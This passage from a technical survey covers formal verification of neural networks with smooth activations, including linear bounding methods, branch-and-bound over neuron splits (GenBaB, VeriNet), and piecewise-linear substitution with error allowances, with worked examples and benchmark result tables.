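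GELU and Swish have no such closed formula. For them, SLiR constructs one piecewise-linear curve above the function and another below it before the optimisation begins. It uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steep the function can be, to ensure that these curves enclose the function between the sample points. The largest gap between a piecewise-linear curve and a line always occurs at the end of a segment, so SLiR can recalculate the offset quickly for each new slope. It also excludes slopes for which some other line would be at least as close everywhere. Without this restriction, SLiR certified 25 images instead of 32 on an MNIST network with Log Log activations.

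Kern and colleagues compared SLiR with LinSyn, SOL (a sampling-based method by Biktairov and Deshmukh) and α-CROWN, the part of α,β-CROWN that optimises lines for the output. The table shows how many images out of 100 each method certified on the networks from Paulsen and Wang's experiments, with counts before and after optimisation for the two optimising methods. The last row counts the images for which an attack found no counterexample, which is the most that any sound verifier could certify.

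| Method | MNIST, GELU | MNIST, Swish | CIFAR-10, GELU | CIFAR-10, Swish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOL | 73 | 76 | 20 | 24 |
| LinSyn | 72 | 76 | 20 | 23 |
| α-CROWN | 64 → 70 | 34 → 47 | 11 → 14 | 2 → 5 |
| SLiR | 72 → 75 | 76 → 76 | 20 → 21 | 23 → 23 |
| No counterexample found | 92 | 86 | 60 | 61 |

SLiR's advantage over the methods without optimisation was small on these four networks, and SOL certified one more image than SLiR on CIFAR-10 with Swish. SLiR's advantage was larger on MNIST with LiSHT, x·tanh(x), where it certified 86 images and α-CROWN certified 9.

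Optimising for the output mattered more on a tanh network with six layers of 500 neurons. α-CROWN's count doubled from 10 to 20, and the closed-formula version of SLiR rose from 16 to 21. On a sigmoid network of the same size, α-CROWN started at 27 and SLiR at 29, but both reached 33. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* likewise reports that a much tighter starting choice for GELU made hardly any difference after optimisation.

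Optimising the lines helped less on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Kern and colleagues suggest that the pre-activation intervals were narrower on CIFAR-10, which would leave less choice of slope. With GELU, the optimised lines still left 39 of the 60 CIFAR-10 images with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

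## Branch-and-bound over pre-activation intervals

Linear bounds often fail to prove true claims because the pre-activation intervals are too wide. Halving an interval divides the limit on the chord's error by four, so branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases with narrower intervals and bounds each case separately. If the bound for a case is still too weak, the verifier splits it again.

A ReLU needs only one split, at 0, because it is linear on each side. For a smooth neuron with the interval [l, u], the verifier has to choose a split point p, which gives the intervals [l, p] and [p, u]. The activation is still curved on both intervals, so the verifier may have to split the same neuron again.

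### The running example in three pieces

On [0, 1], the best lines gave an upper bound of 0.382 for f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x), too weak to prove that f stays below 0.31. Two splits are enough to prove it:

| Range of x | Upper bound on f | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 0.382 | split at 0.5 |
| [0, 0.5] | 0.301 | proved |
| [0.5, 1] | 0.312 | split at 0.75 |
| [0.5, 0.75] | 0.304 | proved |
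| [0.75, 1] | 0.270 | proved |

On [0.5, 1], for instance, the chord below tanh(x) is y = 0.599x + 0.163. The best tangent above tanh(2x) is y = 0.599x + 0.474, which touches the curve at x ≈ 0.605. The two lines are parallel and differ by about 0.312, just above the threshold.

After the first split, the weakest bound falls from 0.382 to 0.312, and after the second it falls to 0.304. The three final pieces cover the whole range, so the claim holds. Interval bounds used a hundred equal pieces to prove the same claim because their error shrinks in proportion to the width of a piece, while the error of the lines shrinks with the square of the width.

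### Splitting the input or splitting neurons

Splitting the input x, as in the table, narrows the intervals of both neurons at once, since 2x and x both depend on it. Input splitting works well for networks with few inputs, and *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) uses it for ReLU networks of that kind. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range once would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

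Verifiers for image classifiers therefore split the pre-activation intervals of selected neurons. If the verifier leaves the other intervals unchanged, the choice of neuron can decide whether the proof succeeds. In the running example, splitting only the neuron tanh(2x) leaves the lower line for tanh(x) at 0.762x. Because tanh(2x) − 0.762x reaches 0.382 at x ≈ 0.532, the verifier's bound stays at 0.382 or above no matter how often it splits tanh(2x). Splitting only tanh(x), at 0.5 and 0.75, proves the claim with the same bounds as in the table.

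A neuron split also leaves the input box unchanged, so the verifier has to account for the split in another way. Consider the case where the input of tanh(x) is at least 0.75. With the tangent at 2x = 1.5, the lines give

f(x) ≤ 0.378 − 0.144x

Over the original range [0, 1], the right-hand side is largest at x = 0, where it equals 0.378, but this case excludes x = 0. Since x − 0.75 is never negative in this case, the verifier can add 0.144·(x − 0.75) to the right-hand side. The x terms cancel, and the bound becomes 0.270.

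The factor 0.144 is a Lagrange multiplier. Any non-negative factor gives a valid bound, so the verifier can search for a good one by gradient descent. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains that neuron splits may not improve linear bounds without such multipliers. β-CROWN introduced this technique for ReLU networks.

### When branch-and-bound ends

Branch-and-bound terminates on every claim with a nonzero margin if it meets certain conditions. The main condition is convergence, which means that for every ε > 0 there is a width such that the computed bound on every narrower piece is within ε of that piece's true margin. The argument for termination is simplest for input splitting.

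Suppose the margin m is positive. Once every remaining piece is narrow enough that the bound's error is below m, every bound is positive and the claim is proved. A verifier that always halves the longest side of a piece reaches this point after finitely many splits.

If the margin is **negative**, some input violates the claim. No sound bound can be positive on a piece that contains this input, so the verifier keeps splitting that piece. If it also runs the network at the centre of every piece, it eventually finds a violation, because the network is continuous, so inputs close enough to the violating one also violate the claim. For the false claim that f stays below 0.30, four halvings lead to the piece [0.5, 0.5625]. Its centre, 0.53125, is a counterexample, since f is about 0.3003 there.

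The verifier must not postpone any piece forever. Otherwise it could keep splitting around a point where the margin is exactly zero and never reach a violation elsewhere. The simplest way to search for violations is to test the centre of each piece, but *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* uses information from the bounds to choose better test points.

When the margin is zero, neither argument applies. The verifier may still succeed, as with the claim that tanh(x) ≥ 0 on [0, 1], which the chord 0.762x proves at once. But it runs forever on the claim that σ(x) + σ(−x) ≤ 1, because no pair of lines is exact on any piece. It can also run forever on a false claim, such as that f stays strictly below its maximum. The only counterexample is the point where f reaches its maximum, and the verifier would have to test exactly that point.

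Margins close to zero also cause trouble in practice, because rounding can determine whether an input counts as a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues explain that in the 2026 competition, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the specification exactly. If the reference run met the output constraints only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool still received full points, but the organisers did not penalise other tools that claimed a proof. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and a timeout carried no penalty, so a tool that could not settle a borderline query was better off giving no answer.

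Linear bounds converge under input splitting if the verifier recomputes all pre-activation intervals for every piece. On a piece of width w, the first layer's intervals have width at most a constant times w, so their linearization errors are at most a constant times w². The next layer's intervals are then also narrow, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. The total error is at most C·w² for small w, where C depends on the weights and can grow quickly with depth.

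For the running example, the error bounds for chords and midpoint tangents give C ≈ 0.48. The margin is 0.0097, so pieces narrower than 0.14 are enough, and eight equal pieces are certain to prove the claim. A margin a hundred times smaller would require pieces ten times narrower. With ten inputs, this could require 10¹⁰ times as many pieces.

### GenBaB

Shi and colleagues developed GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN that splits smooth neurons. It writes the property as h(x) > 0 and looks for a positive lower bound on h:

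1. Bound h over the whole region with linear bound propagation. If the bound is positive, the property holds.
2. Otherwise, store the pre-activation intervals as the first case in a pool.
3. Take a case from the pool, choose a neuron and a split point, and create two new cases.
4. Bound h in each new case, using Lagrange multipliers for the splits.
5. Discard the cases with a positive bound and return the others to the pool.
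6. Stop with a proof when the pool is empty, or without an answer when time runs out.

GenBaB processes many cases at once on a GPU and keeps the rest in main memory. GPU memory can still limit the size of the network. In tests on ReLU networks, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*) found that the adjustable slopes stored for each neuron, not the weights, were the memory bottleneck during branching.

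#### Choosing the split point

The obvious split point is the middle of the interval. GenBaB instead looks for the point p that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines:

P(p) = ∫ₗᵖ (upper₁ − lower₁) dx + ∫ₚᵘ (upper₂ − lower₂) dx

Here upper₁ and lower₁ are the lines for [l, p], and upper₂ and lower₂ are the lines for [p, u].

How much the choice of split point helps depends on the interval. For tanh on [0, 2], with chords as lower lines and midpoint tangents as upper lines, the area between the lines is 0.559 before the split. Splitting in the middle reduces it to 0.124, and splitting at the best point, about 0.90, reduces it to 0.118. The difference is much larger on [0, 5], because the right-hand part of the curve is almost flat and a split in the middle leaves most of the bend in one half. The middle split leaves an area of 0.90, compared with 0.42 for a split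 at about 1.4.

GenBaB calculates the best split points in advance because finding them during verification would slow down every split. For activation functions, it goes through the intervals between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01 and stores the best split point for each in a table. During verification, it looks up the closest stored interval and splits in the middle if the table has no valid point. Building the table took from 49 seconds for sigmoid to 112 seconds for sine, and GenBaB can reuse the table for every query on the same network.

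Even the smallest area between the bounding lines does not guarantee the best bound on the network's output.

#### Choosing the neuron

Computing the exact new bound for every split would take too long, so GenBaB estimates it. Splitting a neuron changes only the bounding lines of the functions that take its value as input. GenBaB recalculates the linear expression from those functions back to the neuron's pre-activation, then replaces the pre-activation with a linear bound in terms of the network's inputs, saved during the first pass. This skips the layers between the neuron and the inputs. Shi and colleagues call the heuristic Bound Propagation with Shortcuts (BBPS).

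BaBSR, an older heuristic for ReLU networks, stops one layer before the split neuron and ignores the remaining linear terms. It takes little compute but is less precise.

In the running example the neurons take the input directly, so the shortcut loses no precision. With the best tangents, the weaker half has a bound of 0.382 after splitting tanh(2x) at 1, but 0.312 after splitting tanh(x) at 0.5. The estimate therefore favours splitting tanh(x), the split that helps.

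#### Does GenBaB converge?

GenBaB saves time by not recomputing the intervals of neurons it has not split, so the convergence argument for input splitting does not apply directly. Neuron splitting can still converge. If the verifier continues until every neuron's interval is narrow in every remaining case, all the lines are close to their curves, and every solution of the relaxation is close to a real run of the network. The errors accumulate from layer to layer, as dReal's tolerances on individual neurons do, but they shrink to zero as the intervals shrink.

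This argument requires the verifier to return to every neuron that still matters and to find nearly optimal multipliers. GenBaB's heuristic chooses the neuron with the best estimated improvement, which does not guarantee that it will eventually choose every such neuron. Gradient descent runs for a limited number of steps, so it may stop before finding nearly optimal multipliers. Shi and colleagues do not claim that the procedure always terminates.

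The loop also has no step for finding counterexamples. According to *SoundnessBench* (2024), verifiers often run an attack, which quickly looks for an input that violates the property, before the computationally intensive part of the search. If the attack misses an existing counterexample, a loop like the one above can only run until its time limit.

Splitting can also fail to make the bounds converge to the function they enclose. CLIPPER, an algorithm by Akinwande and colleagues, verifies physical systems controlled by a neural network. It encloses each nonlinear function in the system's equations between two piecewise-linear surfaces on a fixed grid, then replaces the surfaces with a single pair of linear bounds. It can split the network's neurons or the system's state along a grid line. Splitting the state brings the linear bounds closer to the surfaces, but not closer to the function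 than the surfaces are. If the surfaces are too loose to prove a property that holds by a small margin, the verifier needs a finer grid.

### VeriNet and counterexample-guided refinement

VeriNet split sigmoid and tanh neurons before GenBaB did. It replaces the activations with linear bounds and passes the resulting constraints to a linear-programming solver, which enforces the split constraints directly. It also uses gradients to search for counterexamples near the solver's solutions, so unlike GenBaB's loop, it can refute a claim during branch-and-bound. Its rule for choosing which neuron to split accounts for the split's indirect effect on the bounds of later layers.

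In both *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) and *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), VeriNet's team describes the tool as complete and lists sigmoid and tanh among the supported activations. For these activations, the tool can be complete only on queries with a nonzero margin.

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use spurious counterexamples to choose where to refine their approximation of the network. Their method first bounds each sigmoid with two lines and uses Marabou, a verifier for piecewise-linear networks, to search for a violation of the property. If there is none, the property holds. Otherwise, the method checks whether the violation's values match the real sigmoids. Where they do not, it can add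 a bound made of two line segments that meet on the curve and exclude the false value.

In the running example, the solver might return x = 0.5 with 0.381 as the value of tanh(x). This value lies on the chord, but the true value is 0.462. The method would then add a lower bound made of two chords, one from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.462) and one from there to (1, 0.762). Marabou can split on the two segments as it does on the two phases of a ReLU. This gives the same lower bound as splitting the neuron at 0.5, but the split point comes from the counterexample.

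Adding a bound for every mismatched sigmoid could slow the solver down, so Wu and colleagues allow at most 30 new bounds in the first round and double the limit in each later round. They prove that the method never certifies a false claim and that each refinement removes the spurious counterexample that prompted it. These properties do not guarantee termination, because a relaxation can contain infinitely many spurious counterexamples.

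The experiments combined image classifiers with a second network that generates realistic changes to an image, such as fog or shearing. The generator has ReLU hidden neurons and ends in 784 sigmoids for MNIST images or 3,072 for CIFAR-10 images. Each method had 20 minutes to certify as large a change as it could. For one pair of MNIST networks, the average certified change was 0.104 without splitting, 0.139 with splits on the ReLUs only, and 0.157 when the sigmoids were refined as well. Refining the sigmoids helped on all ten pairs of networks, but on this pair the ReLU splits contributed about two thirds of the total gain.

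### Results on feedforward networks

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on CIFAR-10 classifiers they had trained to resist attacks. Each pixel could change by up to 1/255, and GenBaB had 300 seconds per image. They removed the images that CROWN could certify with its standard lines and those for which an attack found a counterexample, then kept up to 100 of the rest. The counts therefore cover only difficult images, so a count of 82 does not mean that a network is robust on 82% of the test set.

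The table shows how many images out of 100 each method certified. "4 × 100" means four layers of 100 neurons. "Lines only" is α,β-CROWN with optimised lines and no splits, and "basic splitting" uses the BaBSR heuristic and splits intervals in the middle.

| Network | Lines only | Basic splitting | With BBPS | With BBPS and chosen split points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
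| tanh, 4 × 100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| tanh, 6 × 100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| sine, 4 × 100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GELU, 4 × 100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GELU, 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

Choosing the right neuron usually mattered more than choosing the right split point. On the sine network, BBPS raised the count from 9 to 56, and the precomputed split points added only 4 more. They added 8 on the smaller GELU network. On the largest GELU network, BBPS without the precomputed split points did slightly worse than basic splitting.

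With tanh, splitting verified 24 more images on the four-layer network but only 4 more on the six-layer one. With sigmoid, splitting still helped at six layers, raising the count from 43 to 64 on a network with 100 neurons per layer.

Splitting often still helped with larger changes to the pixels. At 2/255, it raised the count from 11 to 65 on the 4 × 100 sine network and from 39 to 65 on the GELU network. At 8/255, the sine count still rose from 2 to 22, but the GELU count rose only from 34 to 35. On a residual GELU network with six convolutional and fully connected layers in total, splitting raised the count from 24 to 74 at 2/255.

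A second set of tests used older MNIST networks and the first 100 test images, without removing the easy ones. The last column counts the images for which the attack found no counterexample.

| Network | VeriNet | Wu and colleagues | Lines only | GenBaB | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid, 6 × 100 | 65 | 65 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| sigmoid, 6 × 200 | 81 | 75 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
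| sigmoid, 9 × 100 | 56 | 96 (disputed) | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| sigmoid, convolutional | – | 63 | 84 | 92 | 97 |
| tanh, 6 × 100 | 31 | – | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| tanh, 6 × 200 | 30 | – | 72 | 78 | 97 |
| tanh, 9 × 100 | 16 | – | 58 | 59 | 96 |
| tanh, convolutional | – | – | 69 | 75 | 98 |

On the nine-layer sigmoid network, the linear bounds alone verified 62 of the 100 images, and splitting verified no more. The attack found counterexamples for only 8, which left 30 undecided. Shi and colleagues think the initial bounds on these images were too loose for splitting to help in the available time, possibly because the network was not trained for robustness. On the convolutional sigmoid network, only 5 images remained undecided.

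Wu and colleagues reported 96 proofs for the nine-layer network, but the attack left at most 92 provable images, so some of the proofs must be wrong if both groups tested the same queries. Shi and colleagues point this out and treat the result as not fully valid. Wu and colleagues proved their algorithm sound, so the likely cause is an error in the implementation or in its floating-point calculations.

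Even 92 may be too high, because an attack can miss counterexamples. *SoundnessBench* provides 26 networks, some with sigmoid or tanh, trained to contain 206 known counterexamples that attacks do not easily find. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these queries must be wrong, so the benchmark can reveal false proofs that a comparison with attacks would miss.

Different linear bounds could also change the counts. GenBaB's splitting does not depend on how the bounds are constructed, so it could use tighter ones, such as those of Kern and colleagues.

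GenBaB also splits the factors of products, which allows it to handle LSTMs and vision transformers. One benchmark with such products uses a network that plans the output of power plants, and the property to be verified includes the physical equations of the grid. The attack refuted one of the benchmark's 23 queries, and GenBaB proved the other 22. Without splitting, α,β-CROWN proved 16. Splitting only the ReLUs, with BBPS choosing among them, proved 21, so also splitting the curved functions and products added one proof.

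## Replacing smooth activations with piecewise-linear ones

Complete verifiers exist for piecewise-linear networks, so one way to handle a smooth network is to replace each smooth activation with a piecewise-linear one and verify the resulting network. Whether the result also holds for the original network depends on how the verifier handles the difference between the two networks.

### Verifying the substitute alone

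The simplest method replaces each smooth activation with line segments joining points on its curve, and ignores the approximation error. The verifier's answer is therefore exact for the piecewise-linear network but does not prove anything about the original.

The running example, f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) on [0, 1], shows that a property proved for the substitute can be false for the original network. Suppose we replace each neuron's tanh with two chords that meet at x = 0.5. The substitute equals f at 0, 0.5 and 1 and is linear in between, so its maximum is f(0.5), or about 0.2995. A complete verifier would correctly prove that the substitute stays below 0.30, but f reaches 0.3003.

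The verifier can also reject a true claim. With 14 equal pieces for tanh(2x) and 7 for tanh(x), the substitute reaches about 0.3013, so the verifier would wrongly reject the claim that f stays below 0.301. This error is easier to catch, because the user can run the original network on the supposed counterexample.

The same problem arises when someone verifies a controller together with a data-fitted model of the physical system. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) points out that finding no counterexample in such a model does not support a sound claim about the real dynamics.

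### Adding an error allowance

To make proofs transfer, the verifier needs a proven limit e on the error of each substitute function p. It then replaces y = tanh(z) with

y = p(z) + ε, where −e ≤ ε ≤ e

and lets the solver choose ε. The true value of tanh(z) is always among the permitted ones, so the new problem is a relaxation of the original network, and any property that holds for the relaxation holds for the network too.

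In the running example, 14 and 7 pieces keep each error below 0.002. The two outputs enter f with weights 1 and −1, so together the errors can change f by at most 0.004. The solver's maximum is therefore 0.3013 + 0.004 = 0.3053, at x = 0.5, where the original network returns 0.2995. The result then depends on the claim:

| Claim | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| f < 0.31 | 0.3053 is below 0.31 | proved for the original network |
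| f < 0.29 | 0.3053 and 0.2995 are both above 0.29 | x = 0.5 is a real counterexample |
| f < 0.301 | 0.3053 is above 0.301, but 0.2995 is below it | the violation exists only inside the allowance |

In the last case, the result doesn't show whether the claim is true. The false claim f < 0.300 would give the same result as the true claim f < 0.301. The remedy is to use more pieces and a smaller allowance. The solver's values of ε help to show where to add pieces, since a large ε in a neuron that strongly affects the output indicates a poor approximation. Wu and colleagues choose the breakpoints for their refinement in a similar way.

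Refinement always terminates if the margin is nonzero. Let E be the largest change in the output that the errors of all neurons can cause. The substitute can be too high by up to E, and the allowance can add up to another E, so the solver's maximum exceeds the true one by at most 2E. For the same reason, the original network's output at the solver's point is at most 2E below its true maximum. Once E is less than half the size of the margin, the verifier has either a proof or a real counterexample. For f < 0.31, half the margin is 0.00485, so E = 0.004 is small enough. For f < 0.301, 47 and 24 pieces would be enough.

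Refinement can go on forever when a property holds with a margin of zero. For the claim σ(x) + σ(−x) ≤ 1, breakpoints symmetric around 0 make the two piecewise-linear substitutes add up to exactly 1, but the error allowance of e on each still lets the sum reach 1 + 2e, however small e is.

### The mixed-integer encoding

A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Binary variables, which must be 0 or 1, can select which piece of a piecewise-linear activation applies.

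Suppose p has k pieces that meet at the breakpoints z₁ < z₂ < … < zₖ₋₁. Let m₀, m₁, …, mₖ₋₁ be their slopes and y₁ the value at z₁. Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, prove that any continuous function of this kind is a weighted sum of ReLUs:

p(z) = y₁ − m₀·ReLU(z₁ − z) + m₁·ReLU(z − z₁) + (m₂ − m₁)·ReLU(z − z₂) + … + (mₖ₋₁ − mₖ₋₂)·ReLU(z − zₖ₋₁)

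Each new term changes the slope at its breakpoint. For tanh on [0, 1] with one breakpoint at 0.5, the formula gives

p(z) = 0.462 − 0.924·ReLU(0.5 − z) + 0.599·ReLU(z − 0.5)

The program then needs four constraints for each term t = ReLU(a). Here a is the distance to the breakpoint, such as z − z₂, and A is a number that a never exceeds in size. With a binary variable w, the constraints are

t ≥ 0, t ≥ a, t ≤ A·w, t ≤ a + A·(1 − w)

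If w = 1, the constraints force t = a. If w = 0, they force t = 0 and require a ≤ 0. The constraints printed in the appendix of Schwartz and colleagues use the pre-activation instead of a, which would put every breakpoint at 0, so an implementation has to add the shift.

The neuron's output is p(z) + ε, where ε is an additional continuous variable. A solver such as Gurobi can then minimise or maximise the network's output. Schwartz and colleagues note that solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou could also handle the substitute, because it is a ReLU network with a bounded error at each neuron. They add that CROWN and DeepPoly would need changes to propagate the errors.

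This encoding uses k binary variables per neuron, or 21 for the running example with 14 and 7 pieces. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses only about log₂ k. It writes z as a weighted average of two neighbouring breakpoints and p(z) as the same weighted average of p's values at those breakpoints. Each piece has a binary code that differs from its neighbour's in one bit, and these bits are the binary variables that determine which weights may be nonzero. The running example then needs 4 + 3 = 7 binary variables, although the number of possible combinations of pieces stays the same. The saving matters most for Ising machines, special hardware that searches for the best setting of a limited number of binary variables.

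### The number of pieces

The chord error bound, M·h²/8 for pieces of width h, determines how many equal pieces are enough. Approximating tanh on [−4, 4] to within 0.001 requires pieces no wider than 0.102, so 79 are needed. Varying the widths reduces this number, because tanh is almost straight near 0 and almost flat near the ends. If every piece has the same maximum error instead of the same width, fewer than 40 are enough.

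The error falls with the square of the number of pieces, so a margin a hundred times smaller needs only ten times as many pieces per neuron. The difficulty is that the number of combinations multiplies with each neuron. A hundred ReLUs have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of phases, while a hundred tanh neurons with 79 pieces each have about 10¹⁹⁰ combinations of pieces. Solvers discard most combinations without examining them individually, but the worst case is far worse than for ReLU.

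Li and colleagues also propose a model that uses steps instead of sloping pieces. On each step, one constant bounds the activation from below and another from above. The error of a step shrinks only in proportion to its width, so the same accuracy for tanh on [−4, 4] would take about 8,000 equal steps. Their encoding would then need 13 binary variables for each of the two bounds, compared with 7 in total for 79 chords.

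For activations that both rise and fall, such as GELU, Li and colleagues write the function as the difference of two non-decreasing functions, which doubles the number of activation variables in that layer. They prove that verification gives a definite verdict for every nonzero margin m once the steps are narrower than |m|/(2C), where C depends on the weights and the steepness of the activations. The guarantee assumes that the solver finds the true optimum, and they warn that heuristic solvers may not.

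### OVERT and control systems

A fixed allowance has to cover the places where a curve bends most, so it is larger than necessary where the curve is almost straight. OVERT avoids this by bounding each nonlinear function above and below with piecewise-linear functions. Sidrane and colleagues designed it for systems in which a neural network controls a physical process in discrete time steps, such as a motor balancing a pendulum. The network in these systems usually has ReLU activations, and the curved functions come from the physics.

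OVERT proceeds as follows:

1. It breaks the equations of motion into elementary functions of one variable, such as sine or x², by introducing auxiliary variables. It rewrites products with logarithms and exponentials.
2. It divides the range of each function into convex and concave parts and bounds each part with chords on one side and tangents on the other.
3. It chooses the breakpoints that minimise the area between bound and curve. For chords, this means that the slope of the curve at each breakpoint equals the slope of the line joining the two neighbouring breakpoints.
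4. It moves every bound away from the curve by a small amount to allow for rounding.
5. It combines the bounds with the ReLU network, copies the system once per time step and passes the resulting mixed-integer program to Gurobi.

A numerical error in the third step can loosen a bound but not invalidate it, because every chord of a convex function lies above the function no matter where the breakpoints are.

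The bounds also have to meet the curve where a convex part joins a concave one, which can make them loose when there are few pieces. In an example with two pieces on each side of 0, the upper bound for tanh on [−π/2, π/2] passes through (0.794, 0.794), although tanh(0.794) is only about 0.661. Sidrane and colleagues used enough pieces in their experiments to keep the relative error below 2%.

OVERT can either search directly for a violation or compute the range of each state variable. The OVERT paper compares it with dReal and with NNV, a tool that computes reachable sets and had to be adapted to discrete time. One task was to show that a pendulum's angle stays above −0.2167 radians for 25 steps, with a controller of two layers of 25 ReLUs. The other involved a cart with a rotating weight over 15 steps, with a controller of three layers of 25 ReLUs.

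| Method | Pendulum | Cart |
|---|---|---|
| OVERT, search for a violation | proved in 77 s | proved in 79 s |
| OVERT, ranges of the state variables | proved in 99 s | proved in 232 s |
| dReal | no answer in 12 hours | proved in 12,655 s |
| NNV | bounds too loose after 483 s | no answer in 12 hours |

The choice between OVERT's two modes mattered more on larger networks. For a cart controller with three layers of 100 ReLUs, computing the ranges took over 18 hours, while the direct search took less than 9 minutes.

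Extra pieces in the equations of motion hardly slowed the solver, whose running time depended mainly on the network's binary variables. This is encouraging for physical systems with a ReLU controller, but less so for smooth networks, where every neuron needs several pieces. Sidrane and colleagues tried one smooth controller, a single layer of 25 tanh neurons for the pendulum. They made it smaller than the other networks because they did not expect the method to scale as well with smooth activations. After 20 steps, the computed ranges were still close to the states reached in simulations.

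### Errors in deeper networks

Approximation errors can grow with depth, as dReal's tolerances do. Schwartz and colleagues bound this growth layer by layer. If the inputs to a neuron have errors d₁, d₂, … and the incoming weights are w₁, w₂, …, the error of its output is at most

Λ·(|w₁|·d₁ + |w₂|·d₂ + …) + e

where Λ is the largest slope of the activation and e is the neuron's own approximation error. Expanding the formula from the first layer to the last gives a total error of the form S₁e₁ + S₂e₂ + …, with one sensitivity S for each neuron.

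Suppose, for example, that f feeds with weight 5 into a third tanh neuron, which gives the network's output. The largest slope of tanh is 1, so the sensitivities are 5 for each of the first two neurons and 1 for the third. With an error of 0.002 at each neuron, the total is at most 0.022, more than five times the total for f alone.

Neurons with a large sensitivity or a wide pre-activation interval should therefore get more pieces. Suppose the three neurons share 21 equal-width pieces, and the third neuron's interval is [−0.1, 1.6] to leave room for the errors of the other two. Giving each neuron seven pieces results in a total error bound of 0.055. The best division, with 10 pieces for tanh(2x), 6 for tanh(x) and 5 for the third neuron, reduces the bound to 0.044.

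Schwartz and colleagues calculate the sensitivities using the steepest slope everywhere and ignoring cancellation between positive and negative weights, so the values are too high. This does not make the final verdict less precise, because they use the sensitivities only to distribute the pieces. The mixed-integer program then computes the combined effect of the individual errors.

### Networks with learned activations

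Dividing the pieces well matters most when the activations differ from neuron to neuron. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), training determines the shape of each activation function as well as the weights. Schwartz and colleagues tested their method on KANs whose activations are weighted sums of Gaussian bell curves.

For each activation, the method first finds the best breakpoints for every possible number of pieces. It uses Richard Bellman's 1961 dynamic program, which builds the best approximation with k pieces from the best ones with k − 1. This produces a table of the smallest error for each number of pieces.

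Choosing one entry from each table, within a total budget, is a variant of the knapsack problem. An entry's weight is its number of pieces, and its value is the reduction in the total error bound. The general problem is NP-complete, but a second dynamic program solves it in time proportional to the budget, the number of activations and the length of the tables. In the experiments, Schwartz and colleagues used an integer-programming solver for this step. They need to compute the approximation only once per network and can reuse it for every query.

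They compared this allocation with one that gives every activation the same number of pieces, also with the best breakpoints. The table shows the width of the computed output range (narrower is better) when each input may vary by 0.01 around zero and the budget averages five pieces per activation. The interval column shows the width from plain interval arithmetic.

| Function or task learned | Parameters | Interval arithmetic | Equal numbers | Optimised numbers |
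|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bessel function | 20 | 1.046 | 1.046 | 1.046 |
| product x₁·x₂ | 60 | 0.937 | 0.936 | 0.964 |
| spherical harmonic | 140 | 3.722 | 3.722 | 2.573 |
| exponential function of 100 inputs | 1,010 | 0.260 | 0.259 | 0.235 |
| knee angle for a prosthesis | 3,616 | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.792 |
| weather forecast | 22,272 | 0.715 | 0.715 | 0.511 |

The optimised allocation gave narrower ranges than equal numbers of pieces on 10 of the 13 networks in the full comparison, and the same range on one. On the other two, the product and prosthesis networks, its ranges were wider than those from both equal numbers and interval arithmetic, so the paper's claim that its bounds are consistently narrower is too strong. Equal numbers of pieces gave no visible improvement over interval arithmetic on seven networks.

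All the ranges may be far from tight. On the region in the table, the product x₁·x₂ varies by only 0.0002, but the computed range for the network that learned it is more than 0.9 wide. Unless the network learned the product very badly, almost all of this width comes from the error allowances. One likely reason is that the same five pieces are used for every query, so they have to cover the whole range of each activation even when the input region is small.

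The mixed-integer programs took a similar time to solve with both allocations, as expected, since the total number of pieces was the same. Computing the optimised allocation took longer than verification on the smallest networks, but a negligible share of the time on the largest. For a fourteenth network, with 53,248 parameters for a power-grid problem, the programs exceeded the limit of 1,000 seconds each for all but the smallest budgets.

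The implementation also leaves a small gap in the proof because it measures each approximation error at 1,000 points and does not correct for larger errors between them. Schwartz and colleagues found these negligible in the cases they examined. The slope-based correction in their theorem could add 0.016 to the measured error for tanh on [−4, 4]. A correction based on the second derivative, as in the chord error bound, would close the gap and add only about 0.000006.

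### Converting the network itself

A developer can avoid the allowance by deploying the piecewise-linear network instead of the smooth one. The proof then applies directly to the deployed network, apart from floating-point rounding.

The change in accuracy is easy to limit if the pieces follow the original curves closely. If the new network's class scores differ from the old ones by at most η, the predicted class can change only for inputs where the winning score leads by 2η or less. The developer can count these inputs in a test set. The new network still has many pieces per neuron, so verifying it takes a lot of computation.

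Coarser piecewise-linear approximations take less computation to verify. Hard tanh, for example, has only three pieces: it returns its input between −1 and 1 and is constant on either side of that range. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) gives exact algorithms for hard tanh, hard sigmoid, leaky ReLU and the unit step. The method represents the reachable values of each layer as a collection of convex sets and splits a set wherever it crosses from one piece of an activation to another. The number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as it does for ReLU.

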